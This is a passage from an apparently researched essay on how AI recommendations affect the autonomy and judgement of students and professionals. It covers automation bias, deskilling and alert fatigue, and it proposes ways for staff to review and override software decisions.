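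The largest test concerned the form that American students fill in to apply for federal financial aid. Many who would qualify for aid never apply. *Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials, one national and one in a single state, of messaging campaigns that reached more than 800,000 students in total. The campaigns had no effect on how many students received aid or enrolled in college, overall or in any subgroup. Changing the wording or timing of the messages made no difference, nor did offering students individual advice.

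With so many students, an effect large enough to matter in practice would probably have shown up. Smaller campaigns had seemed promising, so the difference resembles the gap between the results of academic trials and those of government nudge units. A message can help a student who meant to apply and forgot, but it does little for one who can't get her parents' tax details or has decided that college is too expensive.

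Since the early 2010s, schools in Wisconsin have used a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each pupil's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data and found that it sorted pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

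A good prediction doesn't help a pupil unless the school then does something useful, and a head teacher with one counsellor for 500 pupils may already know of more children in trouble than the counsellor has time to meet. Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual scores, arguing that the state could target help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' surroundings, such as their schools and districts. Suppose 30% of pupils drop out of one school and 3% drop out of another. Extra staff at the first school will reach many of the pupils at risk without anyone having to label a child as a likely dropout.

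This matters for pupils' autonomy as well as for budgets. A score attached to a 12-year-old can change what her teachers expect of her, and she has little chance to dispute it. A school that wants individual scores should be able to say what help a high-scoring pupil would get and why it couldn't offer the same help without the score.

### The charge of paternalism

Jones (2017) argues in *Learning analytics and its paternalistic influences* that learning analytics software treats students as people who can't run their own lives. Learning analytics means collecting and analysing data about learners to improve learning. Jones uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's test of paternalism, which says that one party acts paternalistically towards another if it intends to benefit or protect them, goes against what they currently want, and limits their autonomy.

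He applies it to three systems. Degree Compass, at Austin Peay State University, recommends courses and degree subjects in which a student is likely to succeed. Class120 uses the location of a student's phone to report to professors, and in some cases parents, when she isn't in class on time. The University of Wollongong told instructors which students weren't using the library, so that the instructors could encourage them to go. Library use rose at once, but Jones suspects that students may have changed what they viewed to look good in the data.

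Dworkin's test fits Class120 best. A student who can pass without the lectures may sensibly prefer to work a shift to pay her rent, and the app pressures her to attend. Degree Compass is a harder case because a student who has no idea what to study has no preference for the software to oppose, and Jones knows of no university that would stop students from enrolling solely because of a predicted grade.

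Jones also points out that universities benefit when students take the easiest route to a degree, because those students graduate sooner, which improves the figures used to judge universities. If a university steers students for that reason, its conduct fails the first part of Dworkin's test, because it isn't acting for their benefit. The complaint would then be that the university is serving itself, which is a more serious charge than paternalism and easier to investigate, because an inspector can find out what the designers set the software to maximise.

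Defenders of guidance reply that leaving students alone isn't neutral either. A student whose parents went to university gets guidance at home, while another has to choose from 40 courses before an enrolment deadline with nobody to ask. Ma and colleagues warn that students with full control over an AI assistant may feel overwhelmed, or set the limits so low that they get near-complete answers. Viberg and colleagues cite a study of teachers' professional training in which more choice mostly helped those who already wanted to improve. If pupils respond the same way, free choice will widen the gap between those who are keen to learn and those who aren't.

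Restrictions on software can also build learners' independence. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examined AI mentoring for socioeconomically disadvantaged students. The AI couldn't give them answers and focused on their strategies and reflection. The study concludes that such a system can help students regulate their own learning.

None of this directly shows that unguided choice harms weaker students more than strong ones. To show that, researchers would have to vary the amount of choice for both groups and compare the effects. Xie and colleagues' result fits the idea of a burden, but doesn't show who bears most of it. Codeforces users without links to elite contests improved more slowly if they seemed to rely on AI, but the researchers didn't vary how much guidance users got.

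Even if the reply is right, it justifies only giving students guidance, not using a ranking whose purpose is hidden or that leaves out difficult courses. Jones's best argument is that students who see only courses they will probably do well in have less reason to take an academic risk, and may never discover an interest that their past grades don't predict. A university could answer both sides by first showing the undecided student five courses, including one unlike anything she has taken, and letting her open the full list. It should tell her what the ranking favours and how uncertain the predicted grades are. *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* (Viberg, Poquet and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends letting learners select which data they see and choose among several ways forward.

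### An autonomy budget for one essay

Teachers can work through such questions for a single course or assignment using the autonomy budget that Balzan et al. propose. They distinguish three kinds of autonomy: cognitive (control over one's own thinking), epistemic (the ability to judge knowledge and its sources) and political (the power to question rules and take part in changing them). Introducing software may increase the total amount of autonomy, because it brings some of its own, but a student can still end up with less than she had before.

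Drawing up the budget takes six steps. Teachers list everyone and everything that takes part, describe the autonomy each has now, and describe the planned change. They then discuss its likely consequences, compare the situation before and after, and write a policy. Balzan et al. recommend doing this in words rather than numbers, and repeating it for each setting.

Suppose first-year history students have a week to explain in 1,500 words why Britain's general strike of 1926 collapsed, using three historians who disagree. Their teacher is deciding whether to let them use a chatbot. The case involves the students, the teacher, the chatbot, the company that makes it and the university that pays for it. At present, the teacher chooses the question and the reading, and each student decides which passages matter, whom to believe and what to argue.

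With the chatbot, a student could get summaries of all three historians in a minute and save perhaps four hours. But Balzan et al. point out that someone writing a summary normally has to judge what to include and whether the result is any good. The chatbot makes the first judgement. The student still has to make the second, but if she hasn't read the historians, she has nothing to check the summary against. She therefore loses epistemic autonomy. If the company has trained the chatbot to avoid blaming anyone, she may also never find out about the sharpest disagreement in the reading.

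The teacher can now go through the assignment and decide about each part.

| Part of the essay | If students may use the chatbot freely | The teacher's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking dates and names | The chatbot supplies them | Allowed |
| Summarising the historians | The chatbot decides what matters | Students write their own summaries first, then compare them with the chatbot's |
| Deciding whom to believe | The chatbot decides, if a student asks it to | Students decide, and may ask the chatbot for objections |
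| Writing the text | The chatbot may write most of it | Students write, and the chatbot may point out unclear sentences |
| Setting the rules | The teacher and the company | The teacher proposes rules, and the class discusses them after the first essay |

The policy depends on what the essay is for. In a statistics course that uses the same three books to count how often historians mention coal, a chatbot could summarise them and students would still learn what they came to learn. By their third year, history students who have shown they can summarise a difficult text could decide for themselves when to leave that work to a chatbot.

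Balzan et al. haven't yet tested the budget, and two teachers could fill it in differently. It also doesn't provide a way to weigh four saved hours against a lost judgement, although the word "budget" suggests it should. Balzan et al. also treat software as an actor with its own autonomy, following a school of sociology that counts tools as participants in social life. A teacher who finds this odd can instead ask who makes each decision and what the students would have learned by making it.

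The history teacher can check her policy with a ten-minute exercise. A week after the essays come in, she could ask students to explain in class, without notes or software, where two of the historians disagree and which of them is more convincing. If students who followed the rules can't do it, the policy has left too much of the reading to the chatbot.

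## Keeping professional judgement when software recommends

An emergency doctor has already had the training that a history student is still getting, so her hospital cares less about what she learns from a decision than about how the patient does. Suppose she sees an 80-year-old man who has fallen at home. Software rates his risk of returning within a week as low and recommends discharging him. She notices that he can't explain how he will get upstairs to his bedroom, which the software has no field for, and she keeps him in overnight.

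Professional autonomy is the freedom to use skilled judgement. A score leaves out most facts about a patient, and somebody has to notice when one of them changes the answer. The patient also needs somebody who can explain the decision and answer for it if it goes wrong. Neither reason entitles a doctor to decide just because she likes deciding. Unlike a student choosing a course, she makes decisions whose consequences fall mainly on someone else. A patient she sends home too early might break a hip. How much discretion she should have depends largely on how well she uses it.

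### Competence, values and the case against discretion

*Autonomy by Design* argues that decision support can reduce professionals' autonomy in their own field, even if it doesn't affect the rest of their lives. Part of the argument is about competence, which includes knowing when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows the movement will spoil the image and can pause the scan. Most AI systems give no comparable sign. The score for a patient unlike anyone in the training data looks the same as the score for a typical one, and the system may report high confidence in both. The doctor then has only a general claim about accuracy to go on, so she will sometimes follow bad advice and reject good advice. Over the years she may also get less practice and lose confidence in her own judgement, which makes bad advice harder to reject.

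The other part is authenticity, which means that the values she acts on are her own. If a system gradually shifts her values without her noticing, she can't ask herself whether she accepts the change. The article cites a 2023 experiment in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that secretly favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 30% noticed the slant when it contradicted their existing view, and 10% when it agreed with them. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI made more errors than others on a second set, which they classified without the AI.

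The competence argument is the better supported of the two. The experiments on values were short, and an opinion about social media is very different from a doctor's sense of what she owes a patient. *Autonomy by Design* also concedes that many losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write some code unaided may produce better code with an assistant than she ever did alone.

Professionals also make mistakes without software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an estimate that about 5% of American outpatients, or 12 million adults a year, receive a wrong or missed diagnosis. It also describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Reading work fell by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings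 were no more common. A clinic that kept the old system to protect its radiologists' autonomy would have found about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women. However, the trial didn't measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

Bail hearings provide more direct evidence about discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The cases came from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved well if released, so the researchers developed methods to estimate this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges'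 choices of which cases to override were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. Abolishing overrides would therefore prevent some very good decisions as well as many bad ones. Judges can't easily tell which group they are in, because they never see how the people they detained would have behaved. Accuracy is also only part of a judge's job. If a judge releases a risky defendant because he is a child's only carer, and he then misses his court date, the release will count as a mistake in the data, even though she might reasonably think it was the right decision.

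So the reply refutes any general presumption that professionals know best. But the reply doesn't show that they should simply accept the software's recommendations, because the best judges improved on them. A professional can improve on a recommendation only if she still exercises judgement, and she can stop doing so even while the decision formally remains hers.

### Following advice that is wrong

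Automation bias is the most studied way this happens. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that a new AI product had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
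| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the effect of the wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have raised the figures in the first column. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answer. Even so, the experiment shows that expertise doesn't fully protect radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions.

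Software can also mislead when it flags nothing. In a second study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. Similarly, a low risk score gives the emergency doctor nothing to check and may stop her from asking about the stairs.

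Physicians may defer to human advice as well as to software. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital that replaced the software with a phone call to a senior colleague might therefore have much the same problem, although the colleague could ask about the man's home.

### Having to justify a departure

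Like the college tutor, a doctor may follow a recommendation she knows is wrong because doing so protects her from blame. If she keeps the man in overnight and he turns out to be fine, she may also have to justify using the bed.

The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment that suggests judges respond to this sort of protection. Bail judges in Kentucky received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were responding to something other than new information about the defendant.

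Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a defendant they release commits a crime, they can say they followed the official advice. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a recommendation also saves busy judges the effort of working out what a score implies. In either case, the recommendation influenced judges without giving them any new information about the defendant.

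As a side effect, the recommendations also widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores got lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This could happen even if no judge treated defendants differently by race. For example, if judges in a mostly white county follow 80% of lenient recommendations and judges in a county with more Black residents follow 60%, white defendants will get lenient bail more often. A reviewer who looked at one judge at a time would find nothing wrong.

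Some professionals face more direct punishment for departing from a system's recommendations. NarxCare is an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. *Autonomy by Design* reports that doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers, and can lose their licence and face prosecution as a result. The system looks at a patient's whole history of buying medicines, which can include painkillers for a pet. Professional discretion exists so that a doctor can take such facts into account, but she risks her career if she does.

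### Dismissing warnings because there are too many

Professionals can also become too quick to reject software's recommendations. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it identified 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

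At those rates, about 66 of every 1,000 patients on a ward would develop sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise around 159 false alarms. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about seven times out of eight, so she would learn from experience to ignore alerts, including the 22 correct ones.

The sepsis study tested the model but didn't measure how staff responded to it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined responses, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. But they didn't become less responsive to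 a new reminder the longer it had been in use, and the number of patients they saw made no difference. This suggests that the main problem is the number and repetition of reminders, which a hospital can reduce by switching off the alerts that are least often useful. The study was observational, though, and clinicians may have most reason to put off some reminders when a patient triggers many.

A doctor might well ignore sepsis alerts and also trust a low risk score too much. Both mistakes fit the competence argument, because she has no good way to tell which outputs deserve her attention.

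### Losing the skill

Doctors need to be able to work without the software when it fails. The study that drew most attention to this problem concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

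Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

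This design can't show that AI caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Around the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have been healthier in ways the records don't show, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the inspections took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the second period had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the change in the proportion of men can't explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still thinks other differences between the patients probably affected the result.

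The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software typically raises detection by about eight percentage points, so the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4% if neither the patients nor the endoscopists had changed. The endoscopists may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, but patients with fewer adenomas would also have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because endoscopists in the comparison groups were already relying on it.

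The fall was also larger among the five women, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's fall could be due to chance. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but if AI affected experienced endoscopists in general, the effect should have been easier to see among the men.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable between countries.

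| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland, where endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. An endoscopist who used the AI on Tuesday may look less carefully without it on Wednesday, but recover once it is permanently removed. That would be a change in attention, which is easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the different results don't reflect a dispute between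 opposing research groups.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For many of the beginners, that phase came more than a year after the first, so ordinary practice may have offset any skill they lost by using AI. The experienced group is the better test. Its results make a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, but a smaller loss is still plausible. Together, the two studies give a hospital good reason to measure how its endoscopists perform without AI, but they don't establish that using AI makes experts permanently worse.

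Some loss of skill may also be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists spend less effort on spotting growths, because the software does it reliably, and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their Polish study "hypothesis-generating". We don't know whether the Polish endoscopists used their attention better elsewhere, although they found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

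### Why some staff correct the software and others don't

Research on systems in everyday use shows that their effects depend heavily on the workplace. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode their algorithm, mostly badly. Kosuke Imai and colleagues set up the Dane County bail trial, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that the judge in that trial moved modestly towards the recommendations and became no more accurate.

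Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, with the help of a score that software calculates from the family's records. For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so the screeners saw wrong scores without knowing it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. The screeners changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

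Polish job centres had the opposite experience. From 2014 to 2019, they used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

| Staff | What they had besides the score | What a departure took | What happened |
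|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in one US city | Other reports on the case | The judge's own decision | Most overrides were no better than random, but a tenth of judges beat the algorithm |
| Bail judge in Dane County | The case file and hearing | The judge's own decision | Slightly more agreement with the recommendation, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Child-welfare screeners | The caller's account and the family's records | A supervisor's approval in some cases | Followed wrong scores less often than correct ones |
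| Polish job-centre staff | A conversation with the unemployed person | A change to the profile | Almost no departures |

The information people have explains the pattern better than their formal authority does. The job-centre staff hardly used the authority they had, while the screeners sometimes needed permission and asked for it. When the software got a family's history wrong, a screener could hear a different story from the caller and look up the same records herself, so her information was directly relevant to the error. A judge may learn a lot about a defendant in a hearing, but much of it, such as whether he seems sorry, may have little to do with whether he will come back to court.

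Time pressure and fear of blame probably matter too. The job-centre staff also met people face to face, but they had little time to question a profile, feared trouble with their superiors and tended to believe the software was objective. By contrast, when a screener's supervisor approves an override, the two share responsibility for it. Employers usually require approval to discourage overrides, but it may make a nervous employee more willing to override the software, provided the supervisor is easy to reach and doesn't treat the request as a sign of weakness.

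These comparisons are suggestive at best, because no researcher varied the conditions while keeping the job the same. The studies also measured different things. A count of changed profiles doesn't measure how many needed changing, and it leaves out any employee who got the profile she wanted by recording an answer differently. The cases suggest that a manager who wants useful overrides should first find out what information staff have that the software lacks, then give them enough time and protection to act on it.

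### Doctors and language models

A language model can produce a whole diagnosis with supporting arguments, which is harder to check than a box drawn around a growth. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 and ordinary reference sources got a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the ordinary sources. GPT-4 by itself got 92%, so the physicians mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. Nobody measured why, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because physicians would still have to decide when to change their minds.

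Sánchez suggests that the difference from mammography and colonoscopy comes from how much work it takes to check the software's advice. An endoscopist can look again at the place the software has marked, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning as she would to reach one herself. The idea is plausible and would explain why fluent advice can be either useless or dangerous, but the trial didn't test it.

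Training may not be enough to protect doctors from bad advice. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model's suggestions about six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

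Medical experience may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for those with more training. That figure is very uncertain with so few people, and the residents read descriptions of images, not the images themselves. The mammogram experiment also gives some reason to doubt the finding, because even very experienced radiologists in it often followed wrong suggestions.

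Evidence from real care is more reassuring so far. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. If doctors had copied its output, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a classifier did little better than guessing at telling the two sets apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis in one case out of 50, the notes as a whole would have looked much the same.

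The timing of advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listens to a consultation and makes suggestions while the physician is still asking questions. The study concludes that the value of such systems may depend on how well their output fits into physicians' reasoning, as well as on the model's capability, and reports a sign of overreliance. Early suggestions could remind a doctor to ask a question she might otherwise miss, but they could also shape her view of the case before she has formed her own. This is one reason some designers want professionals to record their own judgement first.

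### Blame without control

Doctors who use these systems can face blame whichever way they decide. A patient may sue a doctor for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring information she had if she rejects a correct one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, now has its first cases naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

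In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

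One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably assumed it was shut, yet much of the blame fell on them. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious errors and lost control. But automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at an especially difficult moment.

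The emergency doctor could end up in the same position. Suppose she has 40 patients on her shift, and the hospital's software has sent her 60 alerts, most of them false. She dismisses one that turns out to be right, and the patient dies. The log shows her name, the time and the word "dismissed". Somebody would have to look for the other 59 alerts, and the log doesn't name the manager who bought the software and set its sensitivity.

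Elish's argument doesn't excuse every professional who works with a machine. If the doctor had plenty of time to read the patient's notes but dismissed the alert without opening them, she deserves criticism. To judge her fairly, an investigator would need to know how often the alerts were right, how long she had to assess this one, what she could see on the screen and what would have happened to her if she had gone against earlier recommendations. If nobody in her position could have picked out the one true alert, the hospital should answer for the death, because only the hospital could have changed the system.

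## Building and testing a way to take decisions back

Whether staff can correct a system depends largely on how the system and the work around it are set up. Suppose a housing association receives 1,000 repair requests a week. Software marks each one as an emergency, which a contractor must fix within a day, or as routine, which can wait four weeks. Repair officers may change any mark but seldom do. Last winter the software marked a broken boiler as routine, although the tenant had mentioned a newborn baby in the last line of her message, and nobody noticed the mistake for six days.

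### Choosing the cases and the trigger

The designer first has to decide which requests go back to an officer. It makes more sense to return only those where a mistake would do serious or lasting harm, and those unlike anything in the software's training data, than to return all 1,000. Returning them all would leave the officers in the same position as the college tutor with 120 students, who ended up accepting everything. The association could return any request that mentions gas, a baby, an illness or heating in winter, along with any that the software classifies with low confidence or a tenant disputes.

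None of these triggers requires an officer to suspect a mistake, which matters because people are poor at judging which cases need their attention. Fügener and colleagues found this when workers chose which images to keep. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in the estimates they had made with the AI had also relied on it more, so an officer may feel sure of a mark because the software chose it.

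The designer also has to decide what happens while a request waits for review. If no officer can review the boiler request until Thursday, the system should treat it as an emergency until then, since a wasted visit costs perhaps £80 and a wrongly delayed one could put the baby in hospital. Officers should also review a small random sample of the remaining requests to find mistakes that the triggers miss. If the triggers return 120 requests a week and the sample adds 30, then at four minutes each the officers need ten hours a week, which the association has to include in their rota.

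### Judging before seeing the output

When a request comes back, the officer should read the tenant's message and choose a priority before the software's mark appears. This step is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think about the individual case. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists for the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise, some had to wait 30 seconds for it,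 and some had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did far better. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

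Forcing didn't raise accuracy over all the meals either. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing design were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. These figures are rough, but forcing seems to have led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. The association might accept that trade-off, because a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit.

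The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. A designer might still prefer judging first to a 30-second wait because it leaves a record of what the officer thought on her own. It won't fully protect her from the software's influence, since the pathologists had also made their own estimates first and the AI still swayed them.

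Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. In general, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Forcing helped everyone spot the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but on the stricter measure only people who enjoy mental effort clearly improved, from 2% to 11%.

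Newer tests cover AI that writes long drafts, which are harder to check than a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't add to people's mental load, while doing both tasks may have been useless or even harmful.

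Participants, however, thought the what-if question was more helpful. A designer therefore can't choose between forcing questions by asking staff which they prefer. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, also cites work in which forcing functions worsened automation bias. The association would do well to start with one short question for each returned request and test it before adding another.

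### Making it possible to disagree

An officer who has formed her own view also needs evidence to check it against, enough time to check it, and the authority to act on it. The child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores could look up a family's records and hear the caller's story. The repair officer should likewise see the tenant's full message, photographs and repair history, and be able to phone the tenant. The officer should also be able to change the mark without asking a manager.

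The screen should let her adjust the mark as well as accept or refuse it. A pipe that drips into a bucket is neither an emergency nor a four-week job, and an officer who has only those two choices may leave the software's mark alone. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people forecast students' standardised test scores and could earn more by being accurate. In one of the experiments, about half the participants chose to use a statistical model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it if they could adjust each forecast, and it made little difference whether the limit was ten percentile points or two. People who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones, because more of them used the model.

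This evidence is about getting people to accept a good model, so it is of little use for learning how to correct a bad output. A two-point limit did no harm because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. If the software marks a gas leak as routine, a small adjustment is useless, so the officer has to be able to overrule it completely.

Changing a mark should also be as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The association can't easily change its officers' attitudes, but it can ask for one click and a short reason whichever priority they choose. It also has to make sure officers aren't blamed more for changing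 a mark than for agreeing with it. If a manager reads only the cases where officers changed the mark, officers will learn to leave it alone, so she should read just as many cases where they agreed.

### Acting on departures and keeping in practice

For each returned request, the log should contain the officer's first judgement, the software's mark, the final priority, her reason and what the contractor found. Somebody then has to look for patterns in the log. If officers upgrade 40 requests in a month and 15 of their reasons mention water near electrical sockets, for example, the supplier can correct the software, and the association can search the routine queue for other tenants with the same problem. Without that search, the upgrades help only the tenants whose requests an officer happened to see. Officers should also hear what came of their corrections, because they are unlikely to keep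 writing careful reasons if they think nobody reads them.

The last step is to schedule practice without the software. Researchers haven't settled how much skill people lose by relying on such systems, but if the software fails during a cold week, the officers will have to sort 1,000 requests themselves. One morning a month, each officer could sort 20 old requests with the marks hidden and compare her answers with what the contractors found. None of the experiments above tested whether such sessions preserve skill, but the sessions would at least reveal a decline early and give the association unaided decisions to compare with the aided ones.

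### Controls on AI agents

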